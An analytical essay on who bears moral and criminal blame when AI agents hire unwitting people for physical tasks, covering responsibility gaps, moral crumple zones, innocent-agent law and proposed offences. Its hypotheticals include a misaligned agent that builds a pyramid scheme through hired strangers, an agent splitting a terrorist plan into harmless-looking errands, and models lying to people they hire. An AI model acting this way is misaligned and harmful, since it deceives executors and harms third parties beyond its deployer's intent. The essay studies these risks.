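The developer couldn't have stopped this message, but it could have trained the model to find out who depends on a supply before having it turned off. Whether it deserves blame depends on how foreseeable such mistakes were and what it did about them. The marketplace could have blocked the posting, but had little reason to block a request to turn off a switch. It would deserve more blame if it had let the agent pose as a human client, because an executor who knew the client was software might have asked more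 questions.

That leaves the model, which chose the step and could have found the email. Krook notes that the law treats an AI system as property or software, without the personhood or guilty mind that responsibility requires. It is also doubtful that a model can be morally responsible. Blaming someone usually means resenting what they did and expecting them to answer for it, and a model can write an apology but has nothing to lose. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* cites the philosopher Christian List's opposing argument that AI systems might bear responsibility themselves, as organisations do. But a company has money to lose and managers who can change how it works, while the letting company's agent has only what its deployer gives it. Even if List is right, blaming the agent wouldn't excuse the people who set it to work.

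### Matthias's responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) makes the best-known argument that AI can leave nobody to blame. It considers machines that keep learning after they leave the factory, but begins with ordinary products. An operating manual describes how a machine will behave, and so transfers control and responsibility from the manufacturer to the operator. The manual can be unwritten. Everyone knows how a candle works, so someone who burns down their house with one is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

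The argument then runs as follows:

1. It is unjust to hold people responsible for what they could not sufficiently control.
2. The manufacturer of a learning machine can't predict what it will do, because its behaviour comes increasingly from its surroundings.
3. The operator often can't supervise it, because it has more information than the operator or works too fast.
4. So neither can justly take the blame for what the machine does as a result of its learning.
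5. Society won't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

The conclusion is that there will be a responsibility gap, a growing class of harms for which nobody is to blame. The argument also depends on the premise that the machine can't bear the blame, which *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* includes in its version.

In one of Matthias's examples, an elevator system that learns a building's traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will shrink overall, but the system learns by trial and error, so some errors are part of how it works.

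Today's language models mostly fit the second premise, but for a different reason. A deployed model's output depends on the text it receives, including web pages and executors' replies, and no developer can foresee all of that text, even though the model itself doesn't usually change with each task. Krook adds that an agent may depart from its instructions because of misalignment, errors or commands a third party has planted in its input.

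But a developer can know a lot about a model's mistakes without being able to predict any particular one. Suppose people carry out a million physical instructions from a developer's model each year, and one in 100,000 injures somebody. The developer should expect about ten injuries, and the chance of at least one is over 99.99 per cent. That chance is about 1 per cent for a deployer whose agents issue 1,000 of the instructions, and 0.001 per cent for an executor who carries out one. The developer therefore has the best reason to expect that someone will get hurt, even though it is furthest from the physical work.

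Matthias rejects this kind of reply in a footnote, arguing that a statistic about elevators in general doesn't guarantee against errors and so doesn't answer the question of responsibility. That sets the standard too high. Drunk drivers who hit a pedestrian deserve blame even though they couldn't have known beforehand that they would hit anyone. Car manufacturers know that people will die in their cars, but that knowledge alone doesn't make them blameworthy. Blame depends on whether the developer neglected precautions that were worth taking. Matthias comes close to this view in another footnote, which allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling risky elevators without proper warnings.

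### Whether adding a person closes the gap

With human execution, a person chooses to perform each action. This deals with part of the third premise, because the agent can't act too fast for the executor to intervene when nothing happens until the executor acts. But the agent may still have far more information than the executor, and task splitting widens that gap.

Matthias considers having a human expert check each diagnosis made by lung cancer software and assume responsibility for it. Matthias calls this the "trivial solution" and rejects it because the software is meant for places with no expert available. The letting company did have an expert available. If the agent had asked the electrician to turn off the power, someone whose job includes tracing circuits would have made the decision, and there would have been no gap in responsibility. A stranger off the street can flip the same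 switch without any way to judge what it does.

An agent's instruction is also less informative than an operating manual. Operators can fairly be held responsible for pressing a button because the manual explains what will happen if they do. The message to the executor specified which switch to turn off but not what would follow. Adding a person to perform the action therefore closes the responsibility gap only if that person knows, or could reasonably find out, what the action will do. Otherwise, it adds someone who can be blamed but doesn't deserve to be.

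Even people who accept responsibility may take less care when software advises them. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* reports interviews with trainee family doctors in Germany, who agreed that "The LLM said so" could not justify a clinical decision. Yet some described feeling relieved when a language model supported them, and some worried that it could make doctors feel less responsible. The study examined feelings rather than errors, so it doesn't show that patients fared worse.

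### Replies to the gap

Several philosophers doubt that responsibility gaps exist or matter much. One reply is that blame belongs to an earlier choice. The letting company could be at fault for giving an agent free rein in an occupied building even if it didn't foresee the switch. Johannes Himmelreich argued similarly in 2019 that commanders can have enough control over the harm an autonomous weapon does to be responsible for it. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* traces gaps to how people structure delegation, and holds that responsibility stays with humans.

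Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp go further and deny that there are any responsibility gaps. In their view, either a harm is nobody's fault, like many accidents, or the blame falls indirectly on people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. They argue that people should worry instead about a "control gap", in which a machine's control over its behaviour falls short of what morality requires. They develop the idea in *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024).

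This reply works well for the letting company, but it may assign too little blame. Suppose a hundred companies are equally careless in how much freedom they give their agents, and only one agent injures somebody. If blame depends only on carelessness, that agent's company deserves no more blame than the others. Many people will feel that the injury calls for more, and some philosophers use "responsibility gap" to mean this shortfall between the blame that people deserve and the blame that seems fitting. By that definition, a gap can remain even when somebody is at fault.

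Another reply is that people can accept responsibility in advance, much as dog owners answer for their dogs. *Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* proposes that hospitals assign an owner to each of six functions before they use a model, including checking that it is safe for the purpose, verifying its output and detecting harm. This helps most when the owner can do something about problems. A marketplace could make every executor tick a box accepting responsibility for the outcome, but an executor who ticked it still wouldn't know what switch 4 supplies.

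Management advice tends to conflate naming an accountable person with sharing responsibility across a system. According to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked 29 experts whether they agreed that "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail", and 72 per cent did. The resulting article recommended naming a human accountable for every decision and governing the whole system, including its developers and deployers. SmarterArticles points out that naming someone is much easier than building a system of shared responsibility, and that the named person may have had little power to stop the agent.

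Other critics think that the gap comes from an unrealistic idea of responsibility. Daniel Tigard argues that no gap remains once the concept is clear. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, also attribute the problem to how people think about responsibility, not to the technology. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, call the control and knowledge conditions a "red herring", because research on the mind shows that people often don't fully understand or control their own behaviour either. If imperfect control ruled out blame, hardly anyone would deserve it. This is a good reason not to demand perfect foresight from developers and deployers. It is a weaker reason to blame the executor, who fully understood the act of turning off a switch but lacked one specific fact.

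Peter Königs asks why a responsibility gap would be bad at all. When a storm injures someone and nobody is to blame, people don't usually think that something has gone wrong morally. One answer is that people can't use a storm to do what they want, but they can use an agent. If working through an agent reliably removed blame, people who wanted something harmful done would have a reason to use one. The die-roll experiments suggest that this temptation is real, since people were far less honest when they could set a machine's goal with a dial than when they reported the rolls themselves.

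### Many hands

When many people contribute to an outcome, it can also be hard to say who is morally responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, which he observed among officials who contribute to a government's decisions. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* distinguishes a backward-looking version, about who was responsible for a harm, from a forward-looking one, about something a group needs to do. It adds that people in such groups tend to play down the ethical significance of their own part. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the supposedly new responsibility gaps created by AI are instances of the problem of many hands or of older puzzles about collective action.

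*Accountability for large language models in health care* gives the example of a patient who follows a chatbot's advice about how urgently to seek care and is harmed by a late diagnosis. The clinician didn't write the advice, the health authority had approved the chatbot for a less risky use, and the vendor disclaims clinical liability. Each has a plausible defence, but the defences are not equally good, because someone put the chatbot to a use the authority had not approved. To find that person, an investigator would have to examine how the parties dealt with one another as well as what each did alone.

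*Responsibility Gaps, LLMs & Organisations* (Constantinescu and Kaptein, 2025) takes this wider view, treating the problem in organisations that use language models as one of many agents, many levels and many interactions. In the letting company's case, the agents include the executor, the company's staff, the developer's engineers and the model. They belong to different levels, since the company can be at fault for a policy that no single employee chose. The interactions matter because the model sent a bare instruction and the executor, seeing nothing odd, didn't question it, and neither looks like a mistake by itself.

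Agents can lengthen the chain further by passing work to other agents. SmarterArticles describes a framework in the journal Digital Society in which the result is a "responsibility cascade", where moral responsibility is gradually lost over the steps of a workflow. For example, one model might plan the work on the flat, another find the switch number and a third write the message to the executor. Each step makes the company's original request look more remote from the injury. Distance alone doesn't make the company less to blame, because it chose to start the chain, but the cascade is a plausible description of how people come to feel about their part.

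So when many people contribute to a harm, several may be to blame even if it is hard to tell which, and that is not a responsibility gap. For reasons like this, *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes splitting the concept into "epistemic responsibility gaps", which concern knowledge of who is responsible, and "control misalignments", which concern control. Better records can show who was at fault, but not when nobody could have foreseen the harm, because then nobody was at fault.

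### The moral crumple zone

When the people most at fault are hard to find, people tend to blame whoever is closest to the failure. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

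One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measured the plane's airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One pilot raised the nose, and the plane stalled (its wings lost lift). The remedy is to lower the nose, but the two pilots pushed and pulled in opposite directions, and neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned, which made the correct move seem wrong. The plane hit the water 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the tubes froze.

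French investigators listed several causes, including how the plane's systems gave feedback and how the crew was trained, but American news outlets led with the pilots' failures. CNN waited until the second half of its story to report that Airbus already knew the tubes could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane. Elish accepts that the pilots made serious errors, but she objects that these drew attention away from the errors of the people who designed the cockpit and certified an autopilot that could hand control to the pilots in an emergency.

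An executor is in some ways better placed than these pilots. The pilots had to supervise a machine and take over when it failed, with seconds to understand what had happened, whereas an executor usually has time to think and can refuse before anything happens. But the pilots had training, instruments and formal authority over the whole aircraft, while the stranger in the basement had only a one-line message. People might blame the pilots for failing to rescue a system that was going wrong, and the executor for following its instructions exactly.

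The executor's knowledge is closer to that of the technicians in Elish's counterexample, the Therac-25. This radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s because of a software error, while its display showed the technician that no dose had been delivered. The press blamed the computer. Elish suggests two reasons why the technicians escaped blame. They had no way of knowing about the error, apart from patients' reports of pain, and the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. An executor who knows as little may still be blamed, because footage of a stranger at the switch could be on the news that evening, while the agent's messages might take months to come out.

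People can make the opposite mistake and blame the software, as much of the coverage did when Andon Market dismissed an employee. Simon Chesterman, an expert quoted in SmarterArticles, sums up the excuse: "The model recommended, the agent acted, the human shrugged." An August 2026 essay on AIhub connects the two mistakes, arguing that calling software autonomous helps deflect responsibility while exposing the workers behind it to liability.

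### Workers who answer for AI decisions

Some workers already have to answer for decisions that software made. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people in the United States who had used workplace AI for at least three months. Six were doctors, who received suggestions but made the final decision. Five were bank workers, who had to explain the result to customers after software approved or refused their loans. Lee and colleagues call these bank workers "explainers-of-record".

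One of the bank workers said of refused customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Another had seen two friends in very similar situations get opposite answers, and could offer little more than an apology. Two described bankruptcies caused by medical costs or natural disasters. They thought the software had missed something important in these cases, but they had few ways to record an exception. Lee and colleagues call this "accountability-authority asymmetry". The workers' position is a small version of the executor's. In one common sense, being responsible means being able to explain the intentions and beliefs behind an action, and these workers had to give that explanation for a decision that was not theirs.

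The other five participants were closer to executors, because their software directed work or made recommendations their employers expected them to follow. One, a recruiting director, said that staff usually went along with the AI's recommendation and that anyone who disagreed had to justify it to the team. Workers in that position can blame the system if they follow a bad recommendation but take the blame alone if they override a good one. They therefore have a reason to comply even when they suspect an error, which makes them a weaker safeguard.

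*When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (Harvard Business Review, 2026) reports on a longer field study that supports part of this. The researchers followed employees in banking, recruitment and biotechnology over several years and found that they rarely passed on an AI system's output unchanged. SmarterArticles adds that when employees could not keep learning from the people they explained the AI's answer to, the duty to explain tended to turn into pressure to accept that answer.

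Both studies examine having to answer for a decision, which is not quite the same as taking the blame for it. Lee and colleagues didn't interview customers or employers, so they don't know how often either blamed the workers. Every bank worker in their sample had the same kind of software, so some of the frustration may come from banking rather than the software's role. All 16 workers also had a job, an employer and colleagues to complain to, unlike an executor hired for $40.

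### Dividing blame by control and knowledge

These cases suggest that each person deserves blame for a harm to the extent that they could have prevented it or refused to contribute, and knew that it was likely or could reasonably have found out. How much checking is reasonable depends on how serious the harm could be, how visible the warning signs are and how easy it is to check. Under this rule, the letting company had a greater duty to check than the executor, because the company could have searched its own email, while the executor would have had to knock on strangers' doors.

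Two people who each knowingly help to hurt someone can both be fully to blame, because one person's blame doesn't reduce the other's. If the executor is innocent, it doesn't follow that somebody else is guilty.

Suppose the agent had told the executor in its message that the neighbour's oxygen machine was on the same circuit, but that the power would be off for only an hour. An executor who read this and turned off the switch would have had both control and knowledge, and would deserve serious blame even though the plan was someone else's. Being desperate for money would reduce that blame somewhat, because it makes refusing harder, but it would not change the company's share.

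Now suppose the executor asked whether anyone else was on the circuit and the agent replied, falsely, that the building was empty. This executor took reasonable care and deserves no blame. The developer might deserve some, because the TaskRabbit test showed in 2023 that a model could lie to a person it had hired, and developers have had years to work on the problem. If the developer and the company had both taken every sensible precaution, nobody would be to blame, and the injury would be an accident. But an executor who turned off the switch, heard a medical alarm through the ceiling and went home anyway would know enough to be at fault for what happened next.

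Finally, suppose the executor finds a folded note taped beside the switch, with the words "Before you turn this off" showing, and doesn't read it because doing so might cost them the $40. They don't know about the oxygen machine, but only because they chose not to find out. Under the rule, this counts as knowledge they could have had in five seconds. They may deserve slightly less blame than the informed executor, since the note could have been about something less serious, such as a freezer, but not much less. The same applies to a letting company that turns off its agent's activity reports so that nobody has to read them.

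## Criminal liability when the person who acts does not know the plan

Blame comes in degrees, but a criminal court must decide whether a particular person committed a particular offence. For most serious offences, prosecutors must prove a guilty act (*actus reus*), such as causing an injury, and a guilty mind (*mens rea*). The mental state required depends on the offence. Murder in England requires an intention to kill or cause serious harm. Some lesser offences require only recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk, and a few require no fault.

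The stranger who turned off switch 4 caused the neighbour's injury but had no idea that anyone was at risk, so they would not be guilty of a crime of violence. The letting company didn't intend the injury either. But if its owner had used the agent to get a stranger to cut the power in order to kill the neighbour, and the neighbour had died, the owner could be guilty of murder. Courts have for centuries dealt with people who kill through others. Most of the cases below come from England and Wales, and the rules differ elsewhere.

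### Guilty people who act through innocent ones

In criminal law, an innocent agent is a person whom someone else uses to commit a crime, and who lacks the knowledge or intent that would make them guilty. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gives an example in its 2007 report *Participating in Crime*. A sender hands someone a parcel containing a bomb, says it is a birthday present and asks them to deliver it. The bomb kills the recipient. The sender is guilty of murder as a principal offender, as if they had delivered the bomb themselves.

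The person who acts may also be innocent because of insanity or age, as vLex's *Secondary Liability In The Criminal Law* explains. Alldridge's *The Doctrine of Innocent Agency* (1990) gives the example of Fagin in *Oliver Twist*, who sends boys below the age of criminal responsibility to steal handkerchiefs.

Courts need this doctrine because an accomplice's guilt normally depends on someone else having committed the crime. The person who carried the parcel committed no crime, so the sender can't be their accomplice. Under the doctrine, courts disregard the carrier's part and treat the sender as the one who acted.

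In the much older case of *Rex v Saunders and Archer* (1573), a husband gave his wife a poisoned apple, intending to kill her. She didn't know about the poison and gave the apple to their daughter, who ate it and died. The husband was guilty of murdering his daughter, although he had not meant her to eat the apple, and his wife was innocent. The case is a less clear example than the parcel bomb, because the husband never planned for his wife to pass the poison on.

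The judges also considered people who order a killing and then change their minds. Someone who expressly calls it off in time is not an accessory, but "private repentance" isn't enough. A deployer who changed their mind about a criminal plan would therefore probably have to do more than close the app, because executors might still be acting on instructions the agent had already sent.

In *Regina v Cogan and Another* (1975), a man named Leak persuaded his friend Cogan to have sex with Leak's wife, who did not consent. A jury convicted Cogan of rape and Leak of aiding and abetting it, and both men appealed. Weeks earlier, the House of Lords had ruled in another case that a man who honestly believed a woman consented was not guilty of rape, even if his belief was unreasonable. The Court of Appeal therefore quashed Cogan's conviction. It upheld Leak's, because he had persuaded Cogan "to use his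 body as the instrument for the necessary physical act".

Krook writes that Cogan "was not charged", but according to Quimbee's *Regina v. Cogan and Leak*, he was tried and convicted. This matters to executors because they too could be tried and convicted before a court accepts that they lacked a guilty mind. Parliament has since changed the law to require that a belief in consent be reasonable, so a man in Cogan's position might well be guilty today.

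Ignorance is no defence to some offences. The Law Commission notes that a person who commits a no-fault offence is guilty as a principal even if someone else brought it about. Driving without insurance is usually such an offence in Britain. An executor who drives a van because an agent falsely said it was insured could be convicted, even if believing the agent was reasonable.

### When the planner is software

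In each of these cases, the person who coordinated the crime had a guilty mind. Krook describes responsibility as moving upwards to that person. More precisely, the court attributes the innocent person's act to someone who already has a guilty mind.

Suppose an AI agent with a lawful goal devises a criminal way to reach it and hires strangers who suspect nothing. The agent is software, so the law does not recognize it as a person or as having a mind. The strangers performed the act without knowing the plan, and the deployer wanted something lawful, so there is no guilty mind to connect to the act.

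The best-known legal models of AI crime, the three proposed in Hallevy's *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), start from a different arrangement. In one of them, "perpetration via another", a guilty human uses a machine as an innocent agent to commit a crime. Bar News' *Machina Sapiens Criminalis* explains that this model treats the machine as having no human attributes. The model still applies if the machine hires an innocent courier, because the guilty human then acts through both, but not if the human at the start of the chain is also innocent.

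Hallevy's "natural-probable-consequence" model could make some of those humans liable, because it covers offences they did not intend but that followed naturally and probably from their actions. Under the "direct liability" model, the AI system itself is the offender. Both models are more controversial than convicting someone who deliberately used a machine to commit an offence.

For most serious offences, if nobody had a guilty mind, there was no crime in the legal sense, only a harm that would have been a crime if a person had planned it. So it isn't quite right to say that in such a case a crime has taken place and nobody is guilty of it. In Cogan's case, the court could hold that a rape had taken place despite his acquittal because Leak had the guilty mind. The distinction between a crime and a harm is little comfort to a victim, but it affects how one counts the gaps in the law.

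### Krook's five scenarios

Krook considers five ways an agent that hires people might be involved in a crime, and asks which of four parties, if any, would be liable in each case.

| Scenario | Deployer | AI agent | Developer | Executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned agent | No | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| Criminal user | Yes | No | Possibly | Depends on knowledge |
| Unknown user | No | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
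| Group of users | Depends on intent | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Many agents | Depends on intent | No | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

Of 20 outcomes, Krook finds a party clearly liable in one, possibly liable in ten, depending on knowledge, intent or negligence, and not liable in nine. Krook treats these nine as evidence of a responsibility gap.

But the nine are parties, not crimes. Five of them are the AI agent, which can't be liable under current law whatever anyone else has done. The other four seem to be two deployers and two developers, and Krook rates one of those developers only "very unlikely" to be liable. None is an executor. Most crimes involve people who are not guilty, such as the shop assistant who sold the burglar a torch, and nobody calls their innocence a gap in liability. A better measure would be how many of the scenarios could leave no one guilty.

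The misaligned agent is the clearest case. A user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and returns weeks later to find that it has built an illegal pyramid scheme. It has hired people on Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, to set up a company and organise weekly meetings, and it has created a fringe religion to inspire followers. If the people it hired suspected nothing, no one is guilty of fraud, because neither they nor the user acted dishonestly.

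This gap may close if the user discovers the scheme and keeps the money, because the user then knows what is going on. The gap is also narrower when somebody dies, because manslaughter by gross negligence requires no intention to harm. It requires only, in the words of an old judgment that Krook quotes, "such disregard for the life and safety of others" as to be criminal. A deployer who let an agent arrange electrical work with no checks might meet that test.

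The scenario also gives dishonest deployers an excuse. A deployer who hopes for a crime can ask only for money and leave the method to the agent, like the people in the die-roll experiments who only had to turn a dial. That is no defence if the deployer intended the crime, but prosecutors would have to prove that intention from a very short prompt.

Liability is much simpler to assign when the user intends the crime. If someone asks an agent to help rob a bank, and it hires people to rent a van, drive it, and teach the user to shoot and pick locks, the user is guilty. A firearms instructor who learns from the agent that the user plans a robbery may be guilty too, but someone who rents out a van and hears nothing about the robbery is not.

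Krook says that if the user then abandons the robbery, the people who helped are immune unless they encouraged it. Parliament has closed most of that loophole. The Serious Crime Act 2007 makes it an offence to do something capable of encouraging or assisting a crime, intending to encourage or assist it. The crime itself need not happen, as vLex notes. A parallel offence covers people who believe that the crime will be committed and that their act will help, although they have a defence if they acted reasonably. The firearms instructor could therefore be convicted even if the user abandoned the robbery.

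In the unknown-user scenario, someone uses a false identity or runs an open model that requires no account. Krook's table puts "no" for this user, but a person who intended the crime is still guilty even if the police can't find them. The problem is a lack of evidence, so better records could help here, though not in the misaligned-agent scenario. Without the chat logs, investigators might not be able to tell which of the two scenarios had occurred.

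Each user in a group may know only part of the plan. Krook suggests that each would be liable for the part they knew about, and that an agreement between any two of them to commit a crime could amount to conspiracy. In a 1985 case, friends agreed to shoot a man in the leg if he was convicted of burglary, hoping to get him a lighter sentence. They were convicted of conspiring to pervert the course of justice. A single deployer who "agrees" on a crime with an agent has nobody to conspire with, since the agent isn't a legal person.

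In the last scenario, agents recruit other agents, perhaps built by rival developers, before any of them hires a person. Krook compares this to terrorist cells, in which each branch knows little about the others. Each added layer makes it harder to prove what the deployer intended and easier for each developer to blame another. But a deployer who set up the system to commit a crime is guilty however many layers there are.

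### When the agent goes further than the deployer wanted

Krook argues that a deployer who intended one crime is generally liable for a larger crime of the same kind if the deployer foresaw that the agent might commit it. The argument relies on *Chan Wing-Siu*, a 1985 case that is no longer good law on this point.

The UK Supreme Court's *R v Jogee* (2016) concerned a man who stood outside a house shouting encouragement while his companion stabbed someone in the hallway. The trial judge told the jury that Jogee was guilty of murder if he took part in the attack and realised that his companion might use the knife with intent to cause serious harm. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the law had taken a "wrong turning" in treating foresight as enough. An accessory must intend to assist or encourage the crime, and foreseeing it is only evidence of that intention, though sometimes strong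 evidence.

The UK Supreme Court illustrates the rule with the example of a person who encourages someone to take a bicycle without permission and return it later. If the taker keeps the bicycle, the taker is guilty of theft, but the person who encouraged the taking is guilty only of the lesser offence of unauthorised taking.

Suppose a deployer asks an agent to have a rival's van stolen, and the agent hires a thief, who beats up a guard. Under the old rule, the deployer could be guilty of the beating because they had foreseen it and gone ahead anyway. Now a jury must be sure that the deployer meant to encourage violence, at least if the guard resisted. If the guard died, the deployer could still be guilty of manslaughter if any reasonable person would have seen that the theft carried a risk of some harm.

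If the extra harm came about through innocent executors, the deployer would not have encouraged a guilty thief. Under the innocent-agent doctrine, the deployer could be convicted only if they had caused that harm intentionally. Foresight alone is therefore not enough in either case, so deployers are somewhat harder to convict than Krook's analysis suggests.

### Encouragement from a chatbot

Software can also encourage a person who already has a guilty mind. According to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*, Jaswant Singh Chail exchanged more than 5,000 messages with "Sarai", a companion he had created in the Replika app. When he told it that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it replied, "That's very wise." On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Chail, then 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. He told an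 officer that he was there to kill the Queen.

Krook presents the software in this case as acting much like a human accessory, and says the judge found that its encouragement was part of the reason for the crime. The judge is more cautious in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023), where he finds that Chail had the idea of killing the Queen earlier in 2021, before he became psychotic. Chail bought the crossbow on 9 November, before joining Replika on 2 December.

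One psychiatrist thought that Chail's loneliness, depression and suicidal state would have made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement. Another thought that its support might have reinforced his intentions. Hilliard, the judge, reported both opinions but gave more weight in his conclusions to Chail's delusions, including the belief that he would be reunited with Sarai after death. Hilliard also accepted that Chail abandoned the plan when he remembered the chatbot telling him that his purpose was to live. Chail received nine years' custody, starting in a secure hospital, and another five years on licence.

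A human friend who sent the same messages might well have been guilty, because even slight encouragement can be enough. Krook cites a 1997 judgment in which the Court of Appeal said it would be enough for a husband to answer "oh goody" when someone tells him they intend to kill his wife. But the friend would also have to intend to encourage the crime. A chatbot has no intentions in the legal sense, and its developer would rarely intend a particular user to commit a particular crime. Under the 2007 Act, a person does not intend to encourage an offence merely because encouragement was a foreseeable result of what they did.

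The plan was Chail's own, so he was not an executor, and his conviction meant that a person was held criminally responsible. The case is some evidence that a chatbot can strengthen a person's resolve, but only weak evidence that an agent could talk someone into a crime they had never considered.

### Executors who would rather not know

Executors do not need to know every detail of a plan to be guilty. Under a 1950 judgment that Krook quotes, an accomplice must know the "essential matters" that make up the offence. A getaway driver needs to know that there will be a robbery, but not the name of the bank.

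A person who suspects the truth but avoids confirming it is wilfully blind, and courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge. Krook mentions it only briefly, in connection with executors who take a "don't ask questions" approach, but many cases could depend on it. Someone who accepts $500 to leave a sealed bag at a station, suspects that it contains drugs and decides not to look may be in the same legal position as someone who looked. Someone who carelessly fails to suspect anything is not wilfully blind.

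Splitting a plan into small tasks makes the people who carry them out less likely to suspect it. In one of Krook's examples, an agent planning a terrorist attack hires different people to buy fertiliser, buy a backpack, rent storage space, find out where a major sporting event will be held and buy tickets to it. Every errand is legal, and none is suspicious on its own. If the agent gave three of them to one person to save money, that person might become suspicious, and a jury could reasonably ask why they carried on.

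The executor who saw the start of a note beside switch 4 and chose not to read the rest would be a harder case. They suspected that turning off the power would cause some problem, but may have been thinking of a freezer rather than a person. A court would have to decide what they suspected, which could be hard to prove. By contrast, anyone who took the RentAHuman job attending interviews under another person's profile would struggle to claim they didn't know it was deceptive.

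The law is less clear about how much suspicion is enough. In 2007 the Law Commission quoted an academic's view that a person could arguably become an accomplice by suspecting that they might be helping with one of several possible offences. *Jogee*'s emphasis on intention makes such a broad rule harder to defend, although a jury can still infer intention from what someone suspected. The same reasoning applies to a company that deploys an agent, suspects it of arranging bribes and switches off its activity reports, since that company has also chosen not to know.

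### The only person the police can find

An innocent executor may still face prosecution. Krook points out that in the unknown-user scenario, the executor would be the only identifiable human, so the authorities would have a strong incentive to find a way to hold that person responsible. Something similar happened after a killing that involved no AI.

On 13 February 2017, two women at Kuala Lumpur airport smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, and he died. Siti Aisyah, from Indonesia, and Doan Thi Huong, from Vietnam, said they had been paid to take part in what they believed was a prank for a television show. Four North Korean suspects left Malaysia, and police arrested the two women.

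If the women's account was true, they were innocent agents. They faced the death penalty if convicted of murder, which in Malaysia requires an intention to kill. Their lawyers argued that the prosecution had not shown any such intention. But in August 2018 a judge found enough evidence to infer that the women and the four North Koreans had joined a "well-planned conspiracy", and told the women to present their defence.

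The case ended without a ruling on what the two women knew. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reports that prosecutors dropped the murder charge against Aisyah on 11 March 2019, after high-level lobbying by Indonesia, but refused to drop Huong's. Three weeks later, after pleas from Vietnam's government and Huong's lawyers, prosecutors offered her a lesser charge of causing injury with a dangerous weapon. She pleaded guilty, and the judge sentenced her to three years and four months from the date of her arrest. DW's *Kim Jong Nam killing suspect freed* (2019) reports her release on 3 May. She was the only person convicted over the killing, according to the South China Morning Post.

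The women's defence may have been legally sound, but each spent more than two years in custody, and diplomacy seems to have helped free Aisyah as much as the law did. An executor hired by an anonymous deployer might be worse off in one respect. The Malaysian prosecutors could name four other suspects, but this executor might have to persuade a jury that the instructions came from someone, or something, that nobody can identify. Saved messages would help show what the executor was told, and perhaps what the agent left out.

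### Proposals for new offences

Krook proposes closing the gap with new offences for deployers, executors and developers. No such change is expected in England. The Law Commission's 2007 report recommended replacing the innocent-agent doctrine with a statutory rule. According to a summary by the US Office of Justice Programs, however, that rule would still apply only to someone who intentionally caused the innocent person to act. Libertas Chambers' *Dr Felicity Gerry KC cited in the Law Commission Consultation Paper* (2026) reports that the Commission's latest consultation, on homicide, makes no provisional proposals to reform the law on accomplices.

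Krook suggests strict liability for deployers, meaning guilt without proof of intent or negligence, where the risk is common knowledge. The model is the Animals Act 1971, under which the keeper of a dangerous animal is liable for the harm it does. This would cover the user who asked only for money. But that Act deals with compensation, and giving a careful owner a criminal record is harsher than making them pay for a bite. A fairer version would allow a defence for deployers who took reasonable precautions. British companies already commit an offence if they fail to prevent bribery on their behalf, unless they had adequate procedures in place.

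Strict liability for executors is much harder to justify. It would convict the stranger at switch 4, who could not have known about the neighbour, and a penalty can't deter people from a risk they can't see. It could also make harm harder to discover, because an executor who realises afterwards that an errand was part of a crime is a valuable witness, but will be less likely to call the police if that means confessing to an offence. Krook's other suggestion, a duty to make checks when a request is suspicious, is more reasonable. An example of such a request is an offer to pass a large sum of money through the executor's bank account.

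Krook also considers making it a crime to jailbreak a model, which means tricking it into ignoring its safety rules. This would allow prosecution before any harm occurred, but it could also apply to researchers who look for weaknesses so that developers can fix them. It would not address misaligned agents, because their deployers haven't jailbroken anything.

Developers are hard to prosecute because a company's knowledge is spread among many employees. Krook draws on an Australian approach called "systems intentionality", in which a company's policies and practices can show its state of mind. A developer that released an agent without testing whether it would hire people for dangerous work might then count as reckless, even if no single manager had made that decision. Krook would also impose strict liability for harms that threaten society as a whole, by analogy with chemical pollution, but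 accepts that this would be hard to apply while nobody can prevent every jailbreak. It also wouldn't cover harm to one person, such as a neighbour who relies on an oxygen machine.

*AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, an article in the *Oslo Law Review*, identifies predictability and the lack of well-defined standards of care as major obstacles to convicting people of negligence. One remedy it examines is an endangerment offence, which punishes someone for creating a danger. Such an offence could apply even if nobody was hurt, so companies that were equally careless with their agents would be equally guilty, including those whose agents injured nobody. Legislators would first have to set out the required precautions in law, and then keep the list up to date.

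Hallevy argues in *The Basic Models of Criminal Liability of AI Systems and Outer Circles* that all three models, including direct liability for the AI system itself, fit within current definitions of criminal law. Krook disagrees because an AI system lacks legal personhood, and also doubts that punishing it would achieve anything. If a court banned one running copy of an agent, its user could open a new chat and start again, while banning the whole model would also punish every user whose copy had done nothing wrong.

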